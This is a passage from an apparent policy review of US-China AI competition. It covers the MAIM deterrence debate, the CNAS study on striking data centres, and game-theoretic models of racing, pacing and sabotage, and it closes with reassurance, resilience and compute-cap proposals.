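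These are one researcher's judgements, and the steps depend on one another. Delaney notes, for example, that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. Still, even with fairly generous estimates, he thinks MAIM will probably not work as a description.

The behaviour of governments and companies so far gives limited support to the idea that the threat of sabotage already restrains AI development. American companies are building enormous data centres in the open and talking publicly about automating AI research. If fear of sabotage were restraining them, they would presumably be moving more cautiously or hiding more of the work. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced that it would attack a rival for crossing a line in AI development. Both may have plans to do so, but those plans can't deter a rival while they remain secret.

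### Objections and replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it would have to start hostilities because of what a research project might produce. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling drew a related distinction between deterring a rival from doing something and compelling it to stop something it is already doing. He considered compelling harder because the rival has to back down visibly. The United States and China are already developing advanced AI, so a state relying on MAIM would often have to compel its rival to stop.

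Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Delaney considers the objections and replies together and adds arguments of his own.

**Thresholds.** AI research can become more automated a little at a time, without an event as obvious as a nuclear explosion. A leader could therefore expand its projects slowly enough that no single step seemed worth a fight. Suppose ten steps would each reduce the follower's share of the good by 2 percentage points. Under the delay test, delaying one step for a year is worth 0.02 to the follower, less than the 0.05 it would lose by attacking. A follower that considered each step separately would never attack, though it would lose 0.20 every year from all ten steps together.

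Defenders of MAIM reply that ambiguity can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. A state could also clarify its limits by starting with minor sabotage and escalating if the rival continued. The aircraft comparison is only partly convincing, because an aircraft crossing a border is easy to recognise and both sides have decades of experience with it. With AI, the follower may not recognise the important step, and the leader may not know which of its many projects provoked the sabotage.

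MAIM works only if rivals find out about a dangerous project in time. Its defenders expect China to penetrate American laboratories and to have months or years of warning as AI takes over more research. Their scenario requires AI to progress at a moderate speed, because China won't have time to respond if progress is too fast, and the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if it is too slow. Even if Chinese spies learned everything about a project, China could still misjudge where it was going. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

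Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the attacker, as Mueller observed in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, but it also makes sabotage less effective as a warning. If an American laboratory blames a failed training run on a software bug, it will just start again. If it knows that someone sabotaged the run but not who, it may blame the wrong country. Russia could exploit this, since it has little hope of winning the race and might gain from a conflict between the United States and China. An attacker could turn the sabotage into a warning by privately admitting to it, but it would then give up the protection that made covert action attractive.

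The United States could protect its projects by moving them underground or spreading training across many sites. The reply is that compute is concentrated today and that moving it would be slow and expensive, which might give China time to catch up. This is a good answer for the next few years, but a weaker one for a policy meant to last decades, because the threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to disperse. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that sabotage could reliably stop a technology that depends on so many people and places, and calculations of what it would take to replace lost compute support their view.

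Data centres serve banks and armed forces as well as AI researchers, so an attack meant only to slow the development of a model could look like the start of a war. Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) point out that most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world with AI. The United States could tolerate an outcome in which both it and China remained powerful. China would also be easier to deal with if it accepted limits on its own AI, and a government frightened enough to attack might well accept them.

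Backing down after an attack looks weak, and American hawks might prevail even if a deal were in the country's interest. The United States might also think China was bluffing, given China's history of "final warnings" that led to little. Delaney suggests that the United States could avoid looking weak by slowing down and saying it was doing so for its own safety reasons. That would be easier if the sabotage had stayed secret.

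Critics also argue that physical attacks on a rival's civilian technology are too far outside normal behaviour for leaders to consider. Defenders reply that strategic thinking can change fast, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. That is true, but governments took many years and several crises to get used to the idea. Cyberattacks are different, since states already carry them out routinely.

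Applying the delay test reveals a larger weakness in the ladder. On its lower rungs, the risk of escalation is small enough for a threat to be credible, but cyberattacks and minor sabotage may delay the leader by only weeks or months, which a leader expecting a decisive advantage could accept. Physical attacks might cause a longer delay, but against a nuclear state the acceptable risk of escalation is so small that the leader has good reason to doubt the threat. On this evidence, MAIM looks much more plausible as a way to make a race slower and more expensive than as a way to create a lasting stalemate.

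Some people would welcome even a slower race. Delaney compares three outcomes: a MAIM conflict that turns into nuclear war, a joint slowdown under threat of sabotage, and an unopposed American race to superintelligence. People who think researchers are unlikely to make superintelligence safe without more time might accept some risk of nuclear war to get the slowdown, but those who expect researchers to succeed anyway, or who consider nuclear war by far the worst outcome, would not. Even if both groups agreed about how MAIM works, they would still disagree about whether to accept that risk.

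### The CNAS study and the reaction in China

The CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, brought the idea of attacking data centres closer to the policy debate in Washington. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. Much of the study is cautious about AGI. Stokes argues that building it would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence at an acceptable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable.

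The study also considers the options of a state that had fallen behind. The state might sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattacks, which Stokes thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the study's observation that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions".

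The recommendations at the front of the CNAS study are milder than several headlines, which made this sound like a proposal to bomb China. Besides the simulated crisis mentioned earlier, they include better ways to track progress towards AGI and diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI. But Stokes did want the government to take the option seriously. At an online event a week later, he urged American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, including strikes before China had AGI.

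In the study, Stokes is reluctant to assume that AGI would quickly lead to a decisive advantage, which weakens the case for strikes. If a state needs years to turn AGI into power, its rival has time to copy the technology or adapt, and a year's delay is worth less. The American arms analyst William Hartung said that attacking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

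The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) used a similar phrase in its headline and accused the study of pushing technological competition towards a hot war. Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that Kurt Campbell had co-founded CNAS before becoming a senior official on Asia policy, and suggested that the idea could reach the government the same way. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if one country could regard another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids as a "strategic threat".

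Global Times took Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had aimed to influence policy from the start. In context, he was comparing AI to nuclear weapons, whose science an earlier generation of policymakers had to learn before they could make sensible decisions.

The misunderstanding matters because the two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Chinese officials entering those talks could now cite a prominent Washington think tank on bombing their data centres. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American ones. Under MAIM, both countries should expect such attacks if they race. The Global Times commentary is not an official statement, but it shows no sign of accepting that rule. It describes an attack on data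 centres as a gamble on war between nuclear powers.

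## When the race itself slows, continues or turns hostile

A government has less reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival would slow down anyway. Several researchers have built mathematical models of when two competitors would slow down. Most leave out attacks and focus on whether each side would prefer a slower race and could slow down first without losing too much. Their results differ even on basic questions, such as whether a greater danger of catastrophe would slow the race, mostly because the models differ in what the players can see and do.

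### A choice between caution and speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), begins with a model of two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because the loser can adopt the technology later.

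If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone then gains 2 from its better chance of winning. The table shows what one country can expect.

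| Choices | Payoff if the shared danger (c) is 1 | Payoff if the shared danger (c) is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the danger is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both were cautious. When the danger is 3, a country does best by copying its rival, and caution becomes stable if each trusts the other to be cautious. A smaller advantage from winning has the same effect as a greater danger. If coming second were worth 7, the better chance of winning would be worth only 0.75, and caution could be stable even with a danger of 1.

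In this model, no amount of danger makes a country slow down alone, because both countries lose c if either accelerates, even if the cautious one builds AGI first. This assumption is strange for accidents, since a careful winner should build a safer system, but it makes more sense for conflict caused by the race itself. The countries also agree about the size of the danger. If one thought it was 1 and the other 3, the first would accelerate, and the second would then do better by accelerating too.

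Real competitors can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Until then, the countries earn money from ordinary AI. Each can be cautious until its rival accelerates, and then accelerate for good. Suppose the danger is 1 and each country earns 1 a round from ordinary AI, or 1.5 in a round when it accelerates alone. Mutual caution then lasts as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below one in three. If the chance is higher, a country gains more from a head start than it would lose in the race that followed.

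A round here is the time a country needs to notice and respond to a rival's acceleration. Mutual caution therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, and easier if countries can check on each other more often. The model also treats AGI as a single event that ends the game, so it would fit less well if AGI emerged gradually, as CNAS warns it might.

### When sabotage is one of the choices

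In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds sabotage to the options open to the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but if the game is played only once, both countries choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that could come from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. In an extension where existential and systemic risks accumulate, the two countries could come to cooperate.

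Repetition makes things worse, which is surprising because it allows the countries in the RAND model to punish a rival for accelerating. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that each country gets 4 a year if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 5 and its victim gets 1. In a single year, sabotage is better whatever the rival does. If the game continues and a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now, permanent cooperation is worth 40. Sabotaging first and facing sabotage every year afterwards is worth 23, so the threat of retaliation deters sabotage in this example.

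Now suppose the first act of sabotage might also let the attacker build a wonder weapon, which would be worth 100 and leave the victim unable to retaliate. If the chance of this is above about 24%, sabotage is the better choice. Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim will still be able to carry it out. Deterrence has the same weakness in the RAND model when AGI is close, so the two models' conclusions about repetition may differ less than they seem to.

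Accumulating risk, by contrast, weakens the case for sabotaging first. A 5% chance of catastrophe in each year of sabotage adds up to 40% over ten years. In the example, this risk reduces the value of sabotaging first from 23 to about 17, and the chance of getting the weapon would have to be above 31% to justify sabotaging first. If the annual risk were 20%, that chance would have to be above 45%.

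### Why shared danger might not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a greater danger of catastrophe would not restrain the competitors at all. It draws on real options theory, which treats the chance to make an irreversible investment as valuable in itself. An investor who waits can learn more before committing, and waiting is normally more valuable when a mistake would do more damage. A developer with no rivals would therefore keep testing a dangerous AI system. But if a rival is about to deploy its own, waiting may no longer protect the developer from a disaster.

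In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. The first to deploy gains V if the AGI is safe, and the other gains nothing. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The first player to deploy can therefore expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from unsafe AGI is the same in both formulas, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, which the paper calls the "cancellation effect". A player prefers to go first if V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

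Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 10. A player would rather deploy first than let the other do so if AGI is worth more than 2, but expects to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than 12. At a value of 8, the first to deploy expects to lose 2 and the other expects to lose 5, so both hurry to deploy AGI even though they expect it to make them worse off. The paper calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If a catastrophe would cost 100, the region extends from 2 to 102.

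This result depends on what the player expects its rival to do. Going first is the better of two bad choices if the rival is about to deploy an equally unsafe system, but if the rival would wait, the player could avoid the expected loss of 2 by waiting too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the rival's acceleration as given because the race has already begun, whereas in the RAND model each country can still choose. Greater danger therefore helps in the RAND model but makes no difference in the other.

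The paper also doesn't calculate what waiting would be worth. Its formulas compare payoffs at a single moment and leave out how much safer the AGI might become if both players kept testing. The paper makes a good case that competitors who can't stop will deploy too early, but it only assumes that they can't stop.

The paper accepts that seeing a rival's progress can change this. A player that can confirm its rival is far from deployment has time to work on safety. But a player that sees its rival is about to finish may panic and deploy an unsafe system first.

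Mistrust of a rival's safeguards makes the result worse. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance, a possible loss of 10 is enough to make the player deploy first, even if AGI is worth almost nothing. A small disaster that made people more afraid of AI could therefore speed up the race, because each player would be more anxious to stop the other from deploying first.

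Sharing the prize slows the race. If the loser received 40% of AGI's value, going first would make sense only if AGI were worth more than 10, compared with 2 without sharing. With an equal split, nobody would have a reason to hurry.

### Slowing down under the threat of a new race

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Other heads of American AI companies, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, soon voiced their support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse when two firms would slow down purely to protect their own profits. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

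Each firm can change its speed, stop or restart at any time. A firm's capability can advance at a maximum speed of 1, while safety advances at a constant speed g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk, λ, of a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. Pacing means that both firms advance at the same speed as safety.

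For a constant risk, the results are as follows:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because they earn more by racing together than by pacing.
- If λ is between that level and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or pace.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm would slow down even against a rival that always races, so constant racing is no longer stable.

This example uses the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, with a constant risk for simplicity. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, safety advances at half speed, and the firms discount the future at a rate of 3. The two limits are then 0.5 and 1. If the risk is 0.9, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing forever is worth 0.345, measured against its starting rate of profit.

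Pacing can last if each firm threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. If its rival noticed at once, a firm that sped up would get 0.345 instead of 0.40. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. For the same reason, two firms already racing could keep racing even though both would prefer to pace.

The threat weakens if a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it, during which a rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the lag and keep it in the race that follows. In the example, racing secretly becomes better than pacing once the lag passes about 0.61 units of time.

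The model's time units have no fixed length. If one unit is five years, the limits are roughly as follows.

| Annual chance of disaster when racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None, because the firms prefer to race |
| 11% | 5 months |
| 13% | 1 year |
| 15% | 21 months |
| 16% | 3 years |
| Above 18% | Any lag |

A seven-month lag, like OpenAI's delay before releasing GPT-4, would be too long at an 11% risk but not at 13%. These figures show that visibility matters most when the firms are only slightly better off pacing, though they aren't forecasts. A firm can shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track its unreleased models.

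Patience helps too. The firms discount the future at 60% a year on this timescale, which is extremely impatient. At 40%, the longest lag in the 16% row rises from three years to almost five.

Faster progress in safety research also favours pacing, because the firms give up less by pacing. If safety didn't advance at all, pacing would mean stopping, and the firms in the example would rather race even at a risk of 0.9.

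### Who stops first

A firm that could never restart would have more to fear from slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this case in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, disaster risk rises as AI advances but comes only from further development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point. At that point, a firm left racing alone would rather stop, so its rival can safely stop first.

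When news of a stop travels slowly, neither firm may dare to stop first. The firm that stopped would fall behind while its rival, unaware of this, kept advancing and creating danger. The race can then continue until disaster is certain.

The firms may also doubt each other's rationality. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm would rather stop immediately if the other did, but suspects that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. At an intermediate level of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

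At that intermediate level, faster detection can initially make things worse. A firm that would soon learn that its rival had stopped may wait for confirmation instead of stopping first, and if both wait, the race continues. Even faster detection solves the problem because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost immediately.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. The difference probably comes from the doubts about the rival and the ban on restarting. A firm that can restart loses little by slowing down for a while to see whether its rival does the same. Governments that don't trust each other might therefore find a temporary slowdown easier to begin than a permanent stop.

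### Close rivals and clear leaders

These models mostly concern equal competitors. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one state starts ahead. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1.

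Suppose the winner takes everything, being ahead matters a great deal, and the two states are equal. The paper's formulas then imply that both race when the loss from a catastrophe would be below about 1.6, and both pause when it would be above about 8.9. Between those levels, either outcome is stable, and the states need to trust each other in order to pause.

A large lead can make restraint easier or harder, depending on how much the follower fears a catastrophe. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. The leader would pause whatever its rival did once the harm from a catastrophe exceeded about 1, but the follower would keep racing until the harm exceeded about 3.7. If the harm were 2, equal states could agree to pause, but in the unequal race the follower would take advantage of the leader's pause by racing. If it were 5, equal states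 would still need to trust each other to pause, but unequal states would pause without that trust.

The leader is so willing to pause partly because it can still win in this model. A leader with a 90% chance in an even contest would win about two-thirds of the time if it paused and the follower raced. Pausing here is closer to careful development than to a halt, which also explains why Roussel and colleagues find that a state may slow down alone, while in the RAND model it never would. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how carefully the winner worked, so one state can reduce it without the other's help.

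One experiment gives some evidence that followers take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. People who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe move, and their general attitude to risk didn't fully explain this. But an unsafe move raised only the player's own risk of a setback, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would behave if their unsafe moves endangered everyone.

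The United States and China are close in the capability of their released models but not in compute, so it isn't obvious which case describes them. Chinese leaders would have more reason to cut corners if they judged the race by compute than if they judged it by the latest models.

### From racing to sabotage

A follower that is far behind may also be unable to deter the leader by threatening to start racing again. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, the leader could break an understanding to go slowly and still expect to win. Sabotage, which MAIM relies on, may then be the follower's only effective punishment. Close competitors can deter each other without sabotage because each is able to race.

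Shared danger can also encourage sabotage if one side refuses to slow down. In the cancellation example, a player whose rival is about to deploy faces a 50% chance of losing 10 in a catastrophe, an expected loss of 5. Going first would not remove this danger, but stopping the deployment would. Suppose sabotage delays the rival long enough for safety research to raise the chance of a safe AGI from 50% to 60%. The expected loss falls from 5 to 4, so the delay is worth 1. If the loss in a catastrophe were 100 instead of 10, the same delay would be worth 10. The size of the loss therefore affects the decision to sabotage, even though it cancels out of the choice between going first and going second.

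The value of sabotage also depends on how large the prize is and how long it lasts. In the RAND example, where the gap between first and second place is worth 8, sabotage that raises a country's chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth 0.8. If the loser can copy the technology quickly, so that the gap is worth only 3, the same sabotage is worth 0.3, and a smaller risk of retaliation is enough to deter it.

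In the pacing model, patience supports restraint because a patient state has more to lose by starting a race that would last indefinitely. But if a rival is pulling ahead whatever the state does, patience weakens restraint, as in the earlier examples of gradual decline.

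## Promises, resilience and agreements that weaken the motive

A state that sees its rival pulling ahead compares attacking now with the future it would otherwise accept. Governments can make an attack less attractive by guaranteeing that state a better future, by making the attack less likely to work, or by limiting the shift in power and letting the other side monitor it. All three approaches require sacrifices, many of them from the side that is ahead.

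### How much the winner would have to leave

In the base example, a war today is worth 5.0 to the declining state. Suppose its rival will gain a decisive advantage next year. If the rival gives the declining state the whole good this year, which is worth 1, and a share s of it in every later year, peace is worth 1 + 9s. This reaches 5.0 when s is about 0.44. A state that is about to lose all its military power therefore has no reason to attack if it can count on keeping about 44% of the good.

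The rising state should be glad to offer this, since the deal is worth 5.0 to it and a war only 3.0. But once it has the advantage, it could break its promise and take everything, which would gain it 4.4, more than four years' worth of the whole good. The loser will therefore discount the promise. If the rising state promises half the good and the loser sees an 80% chance that it will keep its word, the promise is worth only 40% of the good to the loser, which isn't enough.

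Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. Under the strategy they call restraint, it would credibly show that it would not use superior AI to threaten another state's survival. This is narrower than promising a share of everything in dispute. Chinese leaders could believe that their country would survive and still expect to give way on Taiwan and trade, so restraint removes the motive for war only if they think survival is most of what is at stake.

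Restraint would benefit the United States itself by helping it avoid a very costly war. The country showed similar restraint during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. The government would have to make the promise of restraint, even though private companies build the AI, because rivals may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

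### Why the promise is hard to believe

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The "power shift problem" is that good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a country will behave when it soon faces far fewer constraints, and a penalty that looks large now may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. The "type shift problem" is that a government's aims can change. Leaders who do not want to dominate others may start to want to when domination becomes easy. No official has ever held that much power, so nobody has a relevant track record.

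States usually make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it. The cost can take four forms:

- **Tying hands:** the state pays only if it breaks the promise, as when a leader makes a public pledge and would lose face by abandoning it.
- **Sunk costs:** the state pays now, whatever it does later, for instance by devoting researchers to making its AI follow rules.
- **Instalment costs:** the state commits itself to paying later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign military base.
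- **Reducible costs:** the state pays now but recovers some of the money by keeping the promise.

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint here. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one, so it would accept these costs just as willingly. Accepting them would reveal nothing and would not change what the government wanted to do after gaining the advantage.

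A public pledge can restrain even an aggressive government, but only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than the value of domination. In the base example, the penalty would have to exceed 4.4. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to impose a penalty.

Reducible costs look more promising because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it didn't control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. A deposit of money would eventually have to go back to its owner, who could then attack, but chips can stay abroad indefinitely. The deposit of chips would have to be enormous, though, and a country with overwhelming military power might take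 them back. It would at least have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

### Removing the option to dominate

The most complete reassurance, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make domination impossible. For example, American AI systems might be unable to design decisive weapons, or might refuse to design them for anyone. A rival that could confirm this would have no reason to fear being dominated through those systems.

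Confirming such a guarantee is the hard part. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The rival would also have to rule out a secret model elsewhere. Even a research system that looks harmless might make discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the guarantee. Developers could try to make each generation pass its restrictions on to the next, but if they succeeded, they might be unable to correct a mistake in them.

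Guarantees could instead apply to weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Its owner would have a reason to fake an attack to unlock it, and a rival would have a reason to hide a real attack. A missile that disabled itself on entering a particular country's airspace would be easier to trust, because the safeguard would depend only on the missile's location.

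Key American systems, such as military data centres, could also be set to shut down automatically if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked in a similar way, since UN sanctions would return after one party reported a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A rival could try to disable American defences by forging evidence of a first strike. Patell and Guest recognise that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they aren't sure that it should.

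### What Washington could do now

More ordinary measures would make an attack slower and harder to hide. The government could ask companies to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. It could restrict access to any version without that rule, and appoint military leaders with a record of caution. It could also share more information with Congress about secret weapons programmes, some of which the defence secretary can currently reveal to only a few legislators.

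Patell and Guest also suggest that Congress require the president to consult it before a first strike. A requirement worded like a 2014 bill might not cover an AI-enabled strike. That bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and end within an hour. Covert operations present a similar problem, because a president can limit reporting on them to eight congressional leaders.

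These measures would do little to stop a determined president with a compliant Congress. They would help mainly by requiring more people to know about an attack and agree to it, which would give objectors time to act and foreign spies more chances to notice. The United States would give up some secrecy and speed. The measures could also alarm the countries they were meant to reassure, since those countries might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons were close. And once rivals saw that Washington would make binding promises about AI, they might press for concessions unrelated to their survival.

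### How uncertainty and time help

Patell and Guest expect restraint to be much more feasible if an adversary doubts that the decisive advantage will ever arrive. In the base example, the declining state can still fight next year on the same terms if the shift doesn't come, so it needs less protection against the possibility that the shift will come.

| Chance of a decisive shift next year | Share the loser must keep if it gets the whole good this year | Share it must keep if it gets 0.60 of the good this year |
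|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 28% |
| 12.5% | 6% | 41% |
| 25% | 28% | 46% |
| 50% | 39% | 48% |
| 100% | 44% | 49% |

Doubt greatly reduces the necessary promise when the rising state is already generous, but much less when it concedes nothing extra. In the second case, however, a small promise can still be enough if war causes greater losses. If those losses are 0.30 a year instead of 0.10, a state that sees a one-in-eight chance of disaster needs to keep only about 3% of the good, rather than 41%. A weak promise may therefore be enough between nuclear powers if both expect an attack to cause very large losses.

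A temporary promise can also be enough. If the loser expects to recover its position after three years, it needs about 30% of the good during those years instead of 44% permanently. A promise covering the first few years after a breakthrough could give the follower time to catch up or the two sides time to negotiate.

### Protection, threats and rewards

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI development: protecting it, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker.

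Protection includes hiding or hardening data centres, intercepting attacks, and keeping spare capacity. The earlier delay test set the attacker's loss from a covert attack at 0.05 and its gain from delaying a decisive weapon at 0.60 a year. If the target can recover within a month, the attacker gains at most 0.05, which at most offsets the loss and doesn't justify any risk of escalation.

A state that protects itself has to pay for protection in advance, even if no one was planning an attack. Its AI companies also lose efficiency when they duplicate equipment and tighten security, and American companies may resist these measures if they aren't convinced of the danger. An attacker can still look for whatever remains unprotected. If the attacker loses almost nothing by trying, as may be the case with some cyberattacks, even a small chance of success can make an attempt worthwhile.

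A follower may attack before new defences are ready, as in the earlier example of data centres moved underground. It is therefore safer to introduce defences gradually and to start early, before the follower fears a decisive shift.

A state that already has a powerful military can more easily threaten retaliation. American and Chinese forces probably do a lot to deter large attacks on either country's data centres. They do much less to deter small or deniable attacks, because a threat to start a major war over a failed training run isn't credible. A threat to respond in kind may also fail, since a state that is losing the race might accept losing its own data centres if it could destroy the leader's better ones.

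If a threat of retaliation fails to deter an attack and the defender follows through, both sides suffer. Even a successful threat can backfire, because forces that can be used to punish an attacker can also be used to start a war. Better ways to identify the source of a cyberattack have fewer drawbacks. They make threats to retaliate against small attacks more credible and reduce the chance of retaliating against the wrong country.

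A state that fears an attack can make peace more attractive by offering its rival rewards. Mueller suggests technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms, more openness about American plans, or developing AI jointly with allies, who might restrain Washington even if China took no part. He thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, since a rival that has already received a one-time reward has nothing left to lose. A rival may still discount the rewards, because governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

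These approaches can undermine one another. Under MAIM, a state would reassure a rival by leaving its AI vulnerable to attack, so it couldn't also make that AI as safe from attack as possible. Sharing technology with a rival may make it less hostile but also better able to attack.

### When resilience looks like a plan to win

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose centring American policy on protection. Their strategy is to make the AI industry more resilient and to develop the means to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid a disaster however AI develops and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

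Resilience has the great advantage of not requiring trust. The United States could begin without Chinese agreement, and the preparations would also be useful against terrorists, criminals and accidents. If Americans were confident that they could survive a Chinese breakthrough, they would have less reason to attack China to prevent one.

But a country that can withstand an attack on its AI and defeat its rival's newest weapons is also better placed to exploit a lead. Mueller points out that most ways of protecting data centres provide little offensive power. Even so, they reduce the bargaining power of a follower that relies on the threat of sabotage. Chinese officials can also read American arguments for resilience as arguments for how to win. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national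 strategy. A government that wanted to reassure China would do better to start with backup power and malware detection and leave anything resembling a missile shield until later.

Mazarr combines resilience with promises in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this strategy closer to nuclear deterrence than MAIM is, because it relies on surviving an attack rather than threatening one.

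The follower would give up more under the no-attack pledge because it has the stronger motive to attack. It might make the pledge and then break it when a breakthrough seemed near, so the leader would still need protection. The rest of the strategy depends heavily on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If it does, resilience gives both countries time to adapt, and they lose little by promising peace. But if leaders expect one sudden breakthrough, American investment to avoid falling behind will look much like a race.

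### Limits and shared gains

If neither side gains a decisive advantage, nobody has to trust a winner's promises. Governments could agree to cap the compute used in the largest training runs or to delay the automation of AI research. As the self-enforcing slowdowns in the previous section show, both sides may prefer such limits, but they would still have to agree on what each would give up.

An equal cap on compute would require the United States to give up more, since it has about seven times as much as China. A freeze at today's levels would preserve that gap. The naval treaty of 1922 shows the danger of fixing such a ratio. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the limit, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

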